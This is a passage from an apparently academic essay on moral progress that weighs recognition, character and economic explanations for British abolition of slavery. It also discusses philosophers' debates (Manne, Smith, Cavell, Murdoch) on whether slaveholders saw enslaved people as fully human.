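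In 1788 Manchester alone sent Parliament a petition against the slave trade with 11,000 signatures, equal to a fifth of its population. War with revolutionary France then made all reform look dangerous, and the campaign nearly collapsed. It revived in 1806, when Parliament passed an act that stopped British merchants from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. Its supporters presented the act as a blow against France. Parliament banned the British slave trade entirely the next year.

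Slavery did not die out as the campaigners had hoped. In 1823 some of them founded a society for its "mitigation and gradual abolition". Wilberforce also favoured gradual abolition. *Those who wish to see the slave system decline* describes the usual scheme, in which enslaved people would become free at a certain age or after a period of apprenticeship to their former masters. The Quaker Elizabeth Heyrick demanded immediate freedom in an 1824 pamphlet, and by the early 1830s the movement had adopted her view.

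The act of 1833 awarded slave owners £20 million, about 5% of Britain's yearly output, and gave nothing to the roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved. The government finished repaying the debt only in 2015. Children under six became free in August 1834, and everyone else became an "apprentice". As EuropeNow explains in *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, apprenticeship was part of the compensation: field workers were to give their former owners forty and a half hours of unpaid work a week until 1840, and domestic and skilled workers were to serve until 1838. Apprentices could not move freely, and an owner could still transfer them as property if he kept families together, according to Age of Revolutions' *Counter-Revolutionary Jamaica* (2017). Magistrates sent those who resisted to the treadmill. After campaigners in Britain organised again and published the testimony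 of James Williams, a Jamaican apprentice, the colonies ended the system for everyone in August 1838.

### Making distant people visible

Few people in Britain had ever seen a plantation, so the campaigners used objects, pictures and books to persuade them that the people who worked there mattered. In 1787, Josiah Wedgwood's pottery designed a seal that showed a kneeling African in chains with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" Supporters wore the image as jewellery and carried it on snuffboxes. A year or so later, the campaign began to print a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* that showed about 450 people packed side by side in the hold, although the ship had carried more than 600 on an earlier voyage.

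Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published his *Interesting Narrative* in 1789 and toured Britain to sell it. He describes losing his sister to the traders and fearing that the white sailors would eat him. Two records give his birthplace as South Carolina, so historians dispute whether he had lived through the African scenes himself. Following Equiano's thoughts for a whole book made it hard for readers to go on thinking of him as cargo. He also appealed to commercial interest, telling manufacturers that a free Africa would be a vast market for their goods.

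Campaigners for the sugar boycott of 1791 connected the suffering of enslaved people to the sugar that British families ate at home. In a pamphlet that sold tens of thousands of copies, William Fox calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by giving it up for twenty-one months. Clarkson thought that about 300,000 people had stopped eating West Indian sugar. Many were women, who could not vote but decided what their households ate.

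All this fits the recognition account well. The medallion was aimed at people who already accepted that they owed something to a brother, and who had only to recognise this man as one. But it also shows him kneeling, and people can want someone's suffering to stop without regarding him as an equal. Wallace thought the public had reacted more to the horrors of capture and the sea crossing than to slavery itself. Wilberforce wrote in 1807 that the slaves were as yet incapable of enjoying freedom, a remark quoted in the Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters*. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, interviewed in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, adds that almost every European opponent of slavery still believed in racial inferiority, and that the abolitionists hardly ever asked enslaved people what they wanted. Moral concern had widened to include enslaved Africans, and was deep enough to make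 selling them intolerable, but it was much shallower than concern for white Britons.

### Why dislike turned into action

People disliked slavery long before the campaign began. In 1772 Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, ruled that English law did not support holding James Somerset, whose owner had tried to ship him from England to Jamaica, and ordered his release. Burton notes in *Debates over Slavery and Abolition* that many people wrongly concluded that slavery was now illegal in Britain. Slavery continued undisturbed in the colonies. Brown finds that many people before the 1780s were shocked when they learned about the slave trade, called it evil, and did nothing. He thinks this is the normal human response, and that historians have wrongly assumed that people will act on their principles.

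Brown argues that the American Revolution made the difference. While the empire was united, everyone in it except the enslaved profited from keeping quiet about slavery. Once the two sides quarrelled, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British asked why planters who demanded liberty owned slaves. Opposing slavery now brought political and moral credit. The Quakers, who had first given up slaveholding to keep their own sect pure, decided to take their message to the public. Clarkson wanted to make his name. Brown doesn't consider such motives insincere, but they make it unlikely that a sudden growth in virtue started the movement. He gives some credit to a slower change in eighteenth-century culture, which had come to admire intense feeling rather than try to control it. That was a change in acquired character, but it also affected many people who wept over slavery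 and did nothing to oppose it.

The philosopher Agnes Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, draws a stronger conclusion from the same gap. She argues that Britons already knew slavery was wrong, and that even the trade's defenders in Parliament mostly avoided the moral question and talked about national prosperity. A shared expectation that a loyal Briton would support the trade held people back. Abolitionists succeeded, she thinks, by persuading their countrymen that Britain's honour required them to end it. If she is right, much of the change was in how Britons saw themselves, and the recognition account explains less than the medallion suggests. But people who call a practice evil and accept it for the sake of cheap sugar may also be giving its victims very little weight, so Tam's evidence is compatible with both readings.

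In "Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility" (1985), the historian Thomas Haskell tried to explain how people came to feel responsible for distant suffering. Most of us, he wrote, know that strangers are starving abroad and that we could sell the car, fly out and save one of them, yet we stay at home and do not feel like murderers. Haskell thought people feel responsible for a distant evil only if they hold a moral rule that covers strangers, see their own part in causing the evil, know how to stop it, and have a remedy so ordinary and reliable that failing to use it would feel like a decision. He argued that long-distance trade made the last three conditions easier to meet by teaching people to keep promises to strangers and to foresee the remote results of their actions.

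Fox's calculation about sugar fits this theory closely. The usual objection, which the historian David Brion Davis raised in reply to Haskell, is that the Dutch were among the most commercial people in Europe and owned slave colonies, yet produced almost no popular movement against slavery. This does not refute Haskell, who claimed only that markets made humanitarian feeling possible, but it does mean that his theory cannot explain why the movement arose in Britain, whereas Brown's political account can.

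### Economic decline and free labour

The best-known version of the circumstances account comes from Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that profits from the slave trade had helped to pay for Britain's early industry, which then outgrew the sugar colonies. By the early nineteenth century, he argued, the colonies were a burden. They depended on a protected market that raised prices in Britain and hindered manufacturers who wanted to sell elsewhere. In his view, Britain could act on moral objections to slavery because slavery was no longer profitable.

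Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had abolished a flourishing trade against its own economic interest. He is more convincing about 1807, because the movement arose when the trade was at its height, as Brown also stresses. Williams's account is stronger for 1833, when the planters were poorer and had lost many of their seats in Parliament through the previous year's Reform Act.

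Figueroa and Fouka tested what remains of the economic explanation using about 12,000 petitions, the membership of the 1787 society, and votes in Parliament. Industrializing parishes petitioned more. Manufacturers were the largest group among the identifiable signatories of a Manchester petition of 1806, and they tended to sign early. In the votes of 1833, MPs with industrial interests more often supported low compensation for owners and better terms for apprentices. Only one manufacturer in the Commons had links to plantations, compared with 30% of the MPs with merchant interests. But the study found no sign that views on free trade drove the votes, although Williams's argument implies that manufacturers who wanted free trade should have been the keenest abolitionists. Manufacturers apparently had little to gain or lose from abolition.

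Financial interest cannot be the whole explanation either. Only 7% of titled MPs had ties to slave ownership, yet they were no friendlier to abolition than the merchants. Figueroa and Fouka therefore also compared the language of MPs' speeches. MPs with industrial interests spoke more in terms of harm and fairness, even when the subject was not slavery, but they used no more moral language overall. Figueroa and Fouka take this to mean that the manufacturers' concern for others was no greater in total but declined less with social distance. Of the evidence on the British campaign, this comes closest to separating general kindness from the weight people give to outsiders, and it favours better recognition as the explanation. However, it is evidence only about what politicians said, measured with a word list that psychologists made for modern speakers.

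The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues that people tolerated slavery because they could not imagine doing without it, and that this changed only when wage labour offered a working alternative. He thinks moral argument had never been lacking. Gregory of Nyssa had condemned slaveholding outright in the fourth century, to no effect. Hermann takes from Pleasants the point that abolition arguably depended on people tolerating the suffering of British workers, since wage labour had to look acceptable.

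His theory explains why abolitionists worked so hard to prove that free workers would grow sugar more cheaply. It also explains why Britain abolished the slave trade before slavery itself, since planters could, at least in theory, keep their estates going if the slaves they already had raised more children. But wage labour had been common in England for centuries before anyone petitioned against slavery. The experiment with free labour also disappointed its sponsors, as sugar production in the British West Indies fell by about a third in the years after 1838. If people had given up slavery only because they had found a substitute, there should have been a serious campaign to bring it back when the substitute failed. There was no such campaign, and planters asked for indentured workers instead.

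### The part of enslaved people

Enslaved people had resisted for as long as there had been plantations. In 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, began the revolution that created Haiti. Large revolts followed in Barbados in 1816, in Demerara in 1823, and in Jamaica at the end of 1831, when up to 60,000 people rose. The Jamaican rebels killed 14 white people, while soldiers, militiamen and courts killed more than 500 rebels. Angry planters drove out missionaries, who returned to Britain and described what they had seen. Parliament passed the Abolition Act within two years of the Jamaican revolt.

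The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson puts this resistance at the centre of her theory of moral progress. In an interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she argues that people who hold power over others confuse what is right with what they want, and that argument alone rarely corrects them. Her example is Condorcet, a French philosopher who opposed slavery and wanted women to have equal rights at once, but thought that most slaves should wait decades for their freedom. *Contention* can correct this bias. It is collective action that makes it hard for the powerful to carry on as usual, including petitions, boycotts, escapes and revolts. American slaveholders wrote volumes to prove that their slaves were better off than northern wage workers, but slaves kept escaping to the north, and no stream of free workers went south to become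 slaves.

Slave revolts could have influenced Britain in two ways. They may have taught the public that the enslaved did not accept their condition, which would count as recognition. Or they may have made slavery more expensive and dangerous to maintain, which belongs to the circumstances account. By 1832 ministers and officials were certainly afraid that the slaves would free themselves if Parliament did not act. But an uprising in Jamaica in 1760 had frightened the planters just as badly, and no abolition followed. The revolt of 1831 probably moved Parliament partly because the public had been hearing for forty years that slaves were men and brothers. If so, neither the revolt nor the campaign would have been enough alone.

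Tam objects that British abolition does not fit Anderson's own model, which requires the oppressed to take part directly and as equals. Equiano, Ottobah Cugoano and other Africans in London did campaign, but they were a small minority in a movement of white Britons, and slaves had rebelled throughout history without starting such a movement. The objection is fair for 1807 but weaker for 1833, when slave revolts were part of the immediate crisis.

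Anderson wants to show that abolition was progress without assuming that our present morals are right, so she appeals to how people reached their conclusion, much as a doctor trusts a drug because it passed a blind trial. An inquiry that includes everyone affected, she argues, is less biased than one that includes only the powerful. The main criticism of this method, made by Blunden and Lane (2024) in *Vindicating universalism*, is that it already assumes that every human being has equal moral standing. A planter who thought that slaves counted for little would deny that their absence had biased the debate. The criticism seems right to me as a point about proof, but contention could still have changed people's minds, even if Anderson cannot show without circularity that it changed them for the better.

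Anderson's theory is most convincing on what happened after emancipation. Planters and many abolitionists expected freed people to go on working long hours on the sugar estates. In Jamaica, many instead moved to their own plots to grow food, and whites took this for laziness. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson argues that freed people in Jamaica, Haiti and the United States won more freedom through their refusals than white abolitionists' principles would have given them.

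### Factory children, colonized peoples and indentured labourers

If Britons had become kinder in general, other powerless people should have benefited too, especially those in Britain. In 1830, after a large antislavery meeting in Leeds, the land agent Richard Oastler wrote to a local newspaper that thousands of Yorkshire children were living in a worse slavery than any in the colonies. Oastler was an abolitionist himself, and his concern for slaves clearly extended to these children. Parliament's first effective Factory Act became law in August 1833, one day after the Abolition Act. It barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited older children's hours, though many manufacturers fought it.

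Wilberforce wanted to end the slave trade and reform the nation's morals, but in 1799 he also proposed the general ban on workers' combinations, the forerunners of trade unions. William Cobbett, the most popular champion of the English labourer, wrote about enslaved Africans with contempt. Each man cared deeply about one group of suffering strangers and little about the rights of another. This is much easier to explain if people give each group its own weight than if their concern reflects a general level of kindness.

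Manufacturers could oppose slavery in Jamaica at little cost to themselves, whereas shorter hours for their own workers would have cut their profits. Figueroa and Fouka also find that MPs were more likely to vote against slavery when there was labour unrest, which gives some support to the suspicion that abolition served to distract from grievances at home. In *Systematic colonisation and slavery*, Lydon (2024) argues that antislavery gave Britain's rulers moral authority and helped to justify harsh new forms of labour discipline, including the treatment of convicts as slaves.

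Colonized peoples gained some advocates but little protection. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the parliamentary fight after Wilberforce, chaired an inquiry from 1835 to 1837 into the treatment of indigenous peoples in British settlements. Its report condemned the seizure of their land and the accompanying killings, and helped inspire the Aborigines' Protection Society. But Buxton and his allies wanted a more Christian empire, and settlers kept taking land in Australia and southern Africa. The Abolition Act excluded the East India Company's territories, where slavery remained legal until 1843.

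Indenture was a harder test, because it followed directly from abolition. From the 1830s planters in Mauritius and the Caribbean replaced their former slaves with workers from India, who signed contracts for several years and could go to prison for breaking them. Auerbach (2025), in *A Most Imperfect Act of Abolition*, treats slavery, apprenticeship and early indenture as stages of one transition, in which the state took over the supervision of colonial labour. *Emancipation to Indenture* disputes the view of many historians that indenture proves British hypocrisy. It argues that ministers knew the risks and accepted them as a painful compromise for the sake of higher objectives. Abolitionists' protests helped bring about a ban on the emigration of Indian labourers in 1839, but the government allowed it again to Mauritius in 1842 and to the Caribbean soon after, and the system lasted until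 the First World War.

Even the people the navy rescued did not always go free. In *Abolition's Adolescence*, the historian Richard Anderson shows that many of them were orphaned children and that influential abolitionists had proposed apprenticing them.

Other reforms of the period benefited many groups. Between 1828 and 1837 Parliament gave Dissenters and Catholics political rights and abolished the death penalty for most crimes. Industrializing parishes petitioned for parliamentary reform and for the rights of religious minorities as well as against slavery. Figueroa and Fouka attribute these changes to the growing power of a middle class that resented privilege, but a general softening of manners could also have contributed. Better character may therefore explain some of the support for abolition, but it does not easily explain the timing. Petitions rose from about 100 to 519 in four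 years, although the adults were largely the same people. Piety had also not been enough to make people notice the victims. John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", was already devout when he captained slave ships, and he published his attack on the trade only in 1788, more than thirty years after leaving the sea.

### What Britain gave up

Britain continued its campaign against slavery at great expense, which suggests that it did not act only because doing so cost little. Figueroa and Fouka cite an estimate by the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape that the campaign cost British society about 1.8% of national income every year from 1808 to 1867. The estimate includes compensation to slave owners, lost trade and higher sugar prices as well as the navy's patrols. The patrols freed about 150,000 people from captured ships, but also led to deaths, mostly from disease.

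Few governments have paid so much to benefit foreigners, and national self-interest does not easily explain why Britain did. But this national expense was not the same as personal sacrifice, because most of those who paid had no vote and the slave owners received money. Kaufmann and Pape themselves give much of the credit to domestic politics, where governments needed the support of a determined religious minority. This allowed a fairly small number of people who cared intensely to commit everyone else to the cost.

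Without such a movement, abolition could be reversed, as it was in France. The revolutionary government abolished slavery in 1794, during the war and after the rising in Saint-Domingue had made slavery almost impossible to defend. Napoleon restored it in 1802, when he hoped to rebuild the sugar colonies. Britain never reversed its abolition, even when the plantations declined, so by then abolition had more durable support than convenience.

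That support had limits. Most Britons would no longer own a slave or let their countrymen sell one, but they still bought what slaves produced. Until 1846 high duties protected the sugar of freed workers from foreign competition, which cost British consumers about £5 million a year extra. Parliament then decided to phase out the difference in duties, over the protests of many abolitionists, and cheap sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil entered Britain. Lancashire's mills had never stopped spinning cotton picked by American slaves.

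## What slaveholders knew about the people they enslaved

Slaveholders are a harder case for the recognition account than the people who wore the Wedgwood medallion. Most wearers had seldom met a slave and may have needed reminding that an African was a man, but slaveholders lived alongside the people they enslaved and knew their names, families and tempers. If slavery lasted because people gave its victims too little moral weight, slaveholders must have been missing something about them, and it is not obvious what.

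### Laws, Bibles and a diary

In the American South, an enslaved person could not own property, sign a contract or sue, but could stand trial for murder. James Madison, himself a slaveholder, spelled out what this implied in *The Federalist* (1788), where he has an imagined southerner say that a law which punishes the slave for violence regards him as "a moral person" and not merely as property. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, used the same fact against slaveholders in 1852, saying that Virginia would execute a black man for any of seventy-two crimes but a white man for only two of them.

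In 1859 a court in Virginia tried an enslaved woman named Amy for stealing a letter from the mail. Her lawyer argued that the statute applied only to a "person", and that the law did not consider her one. Chief Justice Roger Taney, who had ruled two years earlier in the Dred Scott case that black Americans could not be citizens, held that she was a person and could be punished.

Courts were less willing to treat slaves as people when they were the victims. In Missouri in 1855, a young woman named Celia was tried for killing her owner, who had raped her repeatedly since buying her at about fourteen. State law made it a crime to force "any woman", and her lawyers argued that she had the right to defend herself. The judge would not let the jury consider this, and the state hanged her. He held Celia responsible for her actions but denied her the moral standing to be wronged by her owner.

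Early English planters often refused to have slaves baptised, partly because they feared that a Christian could not lawfully remain a slave. Virginia's assembly settled the question in 1667 by declaring that baptism did not free slaves. In 1807 a missionary society in London published a Bible for slaves in the British West Indies that left out most of the Old Testament, including the Israelites' escape from Egypt. Its editors must have expected enslaved readers to see themselves in that story.

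Fear of revolt led legislators to say openly what they thought was going on in slaves' minds. North Carolina's lawmakers banned teaching slaves to read in 1830 on the grounds that reading tends "to excite dissatisfaction in their minds" and to produce rebellion. Douglass challenged his audience to find such a law about the beasts of the field.

The most detailed record of one owner's conduct is the diary of Thomas Thistlewood, an Englishman who worked as an overseer in Jamaica from 1750 and later owned land there. The historian Trevor Burnard counted 3,852 sexual acts in it, with 138 women, nearly all of them enslaved. Thistlewood also lived for decades with one enslaved woman, Phibbah, and left money in his will to buy her freedom. In 1757, when her owner kept her on another estate and she fell ill, he wrote that he pitied her because she was "in miserable slavery". The year before, he had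 a hungry man whipped for eating sugar cane, then made another slave defecate in the man's mouth. Pain alone would have deterred theft, but Thistlewood added a punishment that works only on someone who can feel disgraced.

### Whether cruelty presupposes seeing a person

The historian Walter Johnson argues that slaveholders valued enslaved people for their human capacities. Owners could teach them, manipulate them through their wishes and control them through their fears. In his account, even torture and humiliation depended on a victim who understood what was happening and could bear witness to the owner's power. Johnson therefore rejects what historians often write, that owners had to dehumanize slaves, meaning to see them as less than human, before they could treat them so badly. He also objects to calling such acts "inhuman", because people who do so set themselves apart from behaviour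 that may well be typical of human beings.

The argument that slaveholders knew the people they enslaved were human is older than the abolition movement. David Livingstone Smith (2025), in *Real Dehumanization*, finds it in a 1680 book by Morgan Godwyn, who attacked slaveowners for claiming that Africans were brutes. Godwyn asked why, if Africans were brutes, owners so often made slaves the overseers of other slaves, a role nobody gives to cattle.

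Kate Manne's *Humanism* (2016) develops the argument furthest. She quotes the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes that killers in a genocide may compare their victims to cockroaches but acknowledge their humanity by humiliating them. The killers also tend to explain why the victims deserve this treatment, and nobody thinks a cockroach deserves anything.

Manne argues that recognising someone's humanity can feed hostility as well as sympathy. She is responding to a version of the recognition account which holds that people treat others brutally mainly because they fail to see them as fellow human beings. Its supporters usually add the historical claim that progress becomes likely, perhaps almost inevitable, once a dominant group sees an oppressed group as human. Manne accepts that seeing someone as human gives us some reason to be kind, because we can imagine what she feels. But someone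 who can love and reason can also plot, compete and despise us. Only a human being can be a rival, a traitor or an insubordinate in the full sense, and these are the people others most want to defeat or punish.

The philosopher Kate Manne uses *Huckleberry Finn* to show how resentment can depend on seeing someone as a person. Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the river with Jim, who has run away from slavery. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks that Huck protects Jim from slave hunters because he has come to see him as a person. Manne replies that Huck is furious with Jim just before this. Jim has been planning to buy his wife out of slavery and to have someone steal their children if the owner won't sell. Huck thinks Jim has forgotten his place and sets off to betray him, but relents when Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had. On Manne's reading, Huck knew throughout that Jim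 was human, and protected him out of friendship. The scene is fictional, so it is not evidence about real slaveholders.

Manne has a related objection to Singer's expanding circle, in which privileged people have only to let others in. She thinks this picture leaves out social rank. People of high rank may know quite well what those below them are capable of, and so have even more reason to keep them down.

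Manne's argument is strong against the idea that owners would have freed their slaves if they had only noticed that the slaves were human, but much weaker against the idea that owners gave slaves too little moral weight. Her newer paper, *Ordinary Cruelty*, traces cruelty to women partly to "devaluation", the sense that certain women do not matter, at least when they threaten privileged men. This is also a failure of recognition, even though the men can see that the women are human.

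### Human and subhuman at once

Smith accepts that slaveholders recognised slaves as human but thinks they could also believe that slaves were not. In his theory, we automatically register anyone with a human form as a human being. But we also defer to experts, and if priests, scientists or politicians say that some group only looks human, we may believe that too. Someone who holds both beliefs sees members of the group as uncanny creatures that seem to break the order of nature, rather than as ordinary animals. Smith thinks this explains the ferocity of some violence better than either belief alone would.

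Much of Smith's disagreement with Manne is about how to interpret people who contradict themselves. We normally make sense of others by assuming that their beliefs fit together, an approach Smith associates with the philosopher Donald Davidson. If an owner calls a man a beast and then has him baptised, we conclude that "beast" was an insult. Smith prefers Freud's assumption that minds are full of contradictions. He cites the historian David Brion Davis, who thought that owners saw enslaved people as "animalized humans" and probably shifted back and forth in recognising their humanity.

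Smith also responds to the philosopher Stanley Cavell's well-known remark that a slaveowner wants a black hand, not a black paw, to serve him at table, and does not try to convert his horses to Christianity. Smith argues that people who deny others' humanity rarely deny that those others look human. They believe the difference lies beneath the appearance, much as people think of a species as having a hidden essence. Wanting a hand rather than a paw is therefore little evidence that the owner saw his slaves as human. Smith is less persuasive about conversion, because an owner who sends for a preacher assumes that his slaves have souls.

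Smith relies on testimony to show that some people mean such statements literally. The slavery advocates whom Godwyn opposed said that Africans had a human shape "yet are indeed no Men", but they had a practical reason to say so, since it excused them from baptising their slaves. Former slaves in the United States often praised a good owner simply for recognising that they were human and not animals. But a former slave who says that an owner treated people as animals may be describing the owner's conduct more than his beliefs. The testimony that is hardest to explain away comes from outside slavery. For example, a Nazi paediatrician told investigators that the disabled children he helped to kill did not qualify as human beings.

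Leading defenders of slavery also explicitly rejected the idea that enslaved people were less than human. In *Sociology for the South* (1854), the Virginian George Fitzhugh attacked scientists who claimed that the races had separate origins. He said their theory contradicted scripture and encouraged brutal masters to treat slaves as wicked beasts instead of "weak, ignorant and dependent brethren". Fitzhugh considered black people human but inferior, and he wanted to keep them in slavery for their own supposed good. Smith grants that slavery can exist without dehumanizing attitudes, so probably some owners held the contradictory beliefs he describes and many others didn't need them.

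Other philosophers avoid the contradiction by distinguishing senses of "human". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025), Adrienne de Ruiter holds that perpetrators often see their victims as members of the human species who can suffer, but do not regard that suffering as a reason against mistreating them. Maria Kronfeldner's *The mirage of a “paradox” of dehumanization* (2025) argues that dehumanization can take several forms and that any one of them is enough for it to be real. On her view, the judge at Celia's trial could dehumanize Celia by what he did, whatever he privately thought she was. Ng's *Humanism* (2021) likewise defends the practice of criticizing injustices as dehumanizing, to which Manne objects.

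De Ruiter's description fits Celia's case, but it is too strong for many owners. By the 1820s southern states generally treated the malicious killing of a slave as murder, at least on paper, so they gave slaves some standing. Elsewhere, according to Manne, Appiah suggests that oppressors usually think their victims matter less, not that they don't matter at all. In this report's terms, the failure was more often one of depth than of width.

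Thomas Jefferson's *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) is independent evidence for this claim. He wrote that black people's "griefs are transient" and that they felt their afflictions less and forgot them sooner. Manne discusses a modern parallel from the philosopher Raimond Gaita. A mother who has recently lost a child watches a Vietnam War documentary in which a Vietnamese woman mourns hers. The mother leans forward at first, then sits back and says it is different for them because they can simply have more children. Jefferson and the mother both recognize that the other people grieve, but think their grief is not very deep.

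Manne suspects that remarks like this can be a defence. The bereaved mother may sense that the other woman's grief is just like her own and push the thought away because it is unbearable, or because her own country helped to cause that grief. If Jefferson did the same, his low estimate of slaves' feelings helped make it possible for him to own them, but was also partly a result of owning them. The main question then is whether owners were unaware of what slaves felt or refused to think about it.

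### Whether they could have known better

Michael Slote argued in "Is Virtue Possible?" (1982) that the ancient Greeks were unable to see what virtue required of them about slavery because of the limits of their culture, and not just because of personal failings. On this view, an otherwise admirable Athenian did a terrible wrong but was not to blame for it, much as a careful doctor in 1700 was not to blame for spreading infection with unwashed hands. This would be the purest form of the recognition account, since people as good as we are would have lacked an insight that we happen to have.

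Michele Moody-Adams replied in "Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance" (1994) that cultures don't make people blind, because the people who keep a culture going can also question it. She revived the medieval idea of *affected ignorance*, choosing not to know what one can and should know. It takes ordinary forms, such as torturers using harmless names for what they do, or employers asking for results but preferring not to hear how their staff get them. The form most relevant to slaveholders is refusing to consider that the customs one lives by might be wrong. If slaveholders were ignorant in this way, they are to blame for their ignorance as well as for the slavery, and they could have overcome that ignorance without any new discovery.

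The Greeks had at least some access to the truth about slavery. Aristotle, who defended slavery, reports that others thought it contrary to nature and therefore unjust. The orator Alcidamas said that nature had made no one a slave. Any free Greek could imagine being a slave, because he might become one if his city lost a war.

American slaveholders provide better examples of affected ignorance. Mary Chesnut, a planter's wife in South Carolina, wrote in her diary in 1861 that any lady could name the father of the mixed-race children in every household but her own, and seemed to think that those in her own "drop from the clouds". In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he called drapetomania. His diagnosis let owners avoid considering that slaves might run away because they wanted to be free.

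But people can deliberately avoid a truth only if they already suspect it. Chesnut's neighbours clearly did, since they readily saw the same facts in other families. It is much harder to show that an ordinary Athenian suspected slavery was unjust, because every society he knew of practised it and hardly anyone spoke against it. Moody-Adams's argument is therefore stronger for South Carolina in the 1850s than for Athens.

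In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Bernard Williams argued that the Greeks regarded enslavement as one of the worst disasters that could befall anyone, and did not mistake slaves for a lower kind of being. Aristotle was unusual in trying to prove that slavery was just. Most Greeks thought it was necessary because they could not imagine the life of their city without it, so they rarely asked whether it was just.

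Pasion's career supports Williams's view. Pasion came to Athens as a slave, worked in a bank, won his freedom and became one of the richest men in the city, with slaves of his own. He seems to have regarded slavery as a misfortune to escape rather than an injustice to abolish. Because he had been a slave himself, it is hard to argue, as Slote might, that he didn't understand what slavery was like, or, as Moody-Adams might, that he had avoided finding out.

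If Williams is right, we can blame a Greek master for being crueller than he needed to be, but there is little point in blaming him for the institution. He mainly lacked a workable alternative, which is close to what Pleasants says about the British and wage labour. In that case, abolition would have begun with a change of circumstances, after which people who had long known that slavery was a calamity could also recognise it as an injustice.

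Some slaveholders in Virginia, who could also plead necessity, recognized that it was an excuse. Patrick Henry wrote to a Quaker in 1773 that he owned slaves because of the "general inconvenience of living here without them", and that he could not justify it. In 1814 a younger Virginian, Edward Coles, asked Jefferson to lead a campaign for emancipation. Jefferson agreed that slavery was wrong but said he was too old, and advised Coles to stay in Virginia and look after the slaves he had. Jefferson himself owned about 600 people over his lifetime and freed seven. Coles took his slaves to Illinois in 1819, freed them and gave them land.

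Coles and Jefferson came from the same class and condemned slavery in similar terms, so neither Slote's excuse nor Williams's explanation accounts for the difference between them. Coles may have been the better man. Jefferson thought that slaves' griefs soon passed, and Coles may also have given slaves more weight than Jefferson did.

### Knowing and acknowledging

Cavell's work offers a way to describe someone like Henry, who knew he was doing wrong and carried on. His "Knowing and Acknowledging" (1969) considers what we owe to a person in pain. Someone who ignores pain he knows about has the information but fails to acknowledge it. To acknowledge the pain, he would have to do or reveal something because of what he knows, if only by admitting that it makes a claim on him. Cavell treats this failure as something present in the person, "a confusion, an indifference, a callousness, an exhaustion,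 a coldness", whereas ignorance is just a gap in knowledge.

In *The Claim of Reason* (1979), Cavell applies the distinction to the slaveholder. An owner may say that slaves are not human beings, but his dealings with them show that he does not believe it. He believes that some human beings are slaves. Cavell thinks that such a man is missing something about himself, or about his connection with these people. He takes himself to be private with respect to them, as if they could not know him. For example, an owner might discuss the sale of a man while that man is serving him dinner. The owner knows that the man can hear and understand him, and may even enjoy knowing it, but it does not occur to him that the man is also in a position to judge him.

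Cavell's slaveholder cannot plead ignorance. More facts about slaves would not help him, and neither would a medallion, unless it made him feel that its question was addressed to him. In *Soul-Blindness, Police Orders and Black Lives Matter* (2016), Havercroft and Owen develop a related idea of Cavell's, "soul blindness", as a distinct injustice of perception. They think soul blindness and the social order that assigns people their places sustain each other. If so, owners could not easily have acknowledged slaves one at a time while slavery stayed as it was.

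Indifference, callousness and coldness are faults of character, but confusion and exhaustion need not be. If most slaveholders failed because they were callous, then the recognition account describes the same defect as the character account.

### Murdoch's mother-in-law

Iris Murdoch argued that seeing another person justly is a moral achievement in itself. In "The Idea of Perfection", republished in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she imagines a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. The daughter-in-law is good-hearted, but the mother finds her common, noisy and tiresomely childish. Even so, she behaves beautifully to the girl from the beginning. To make sure the mother's outward behaviour cannot change, Murdoch supposes that the couple have emigrated or that the young woman has died.

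The mother tells herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides to look again instead of settling into her grievance. Gradually she comes to find her daughter-in-law refreshingly simple instead of vulgar, and delightfully youthful instead of childish. The mother's conduct hasn't changed and she has learned no new facts, but Murdoch thinks she has been morally active the whole time and has made progress. Murdoch calls this activity *attention*, a term she took from Simone Weil, and describes it as a just and loving gaze directed at an individual.

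A sceptic can object that the mother may be deceiving herself because she wants her son to be happy. Murdoch concedes that this sometimes happens, but stipulates that in her example the new view is the just one. That is fair in a thought experiment, but a historian who has only the outward behaviour cannot stipulate this.

If Murdoch is right, better recognition can be better character. Jealousy and snobbery distorted the mother's view, and she corrected it by being honest about them. An owner who looked again at the people he enslaved with the same honesty would become a better man in seeing them justly, and it would make no sense to ask whether better character or better recognition explained his conduct. Sauer and colleagues list expanding the moral circle and improving moral motivation as separate types of moral progress, but this single change could count as both.

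The calculation in the first section treated general concern (c) and the weight given to a group (w) as independent, but they may not be. Suppose c rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and this leads people to look harder at the victims, which raises w from 0.2 to 0.3. The product rises from 10 to 18, which is enough to stop the harm at a cost of 15. If w had stayed at 0.2, the product would have reached only 12. Most of the gain comes from better recognition, although a change in character started it.

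Murdoch uses "attention" to mean a gaze that is both loving and accurate. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a skilled torturer also studies his victim closely, and Thistlewood knew just how to disgrace a man. Attention in her sense therefore already includes the concern that comes first in the character account.

### When the two accounts separate

The two accounts describe the same change when someone overcomes a fault, such as greed, pride or coldness, that had kept them from giving proper weight to relevant facts that were already easy to see. This would have been true of a slaveholder like Henry if he had freed his slaves, but it isn't true of everyone whose view of others improves.

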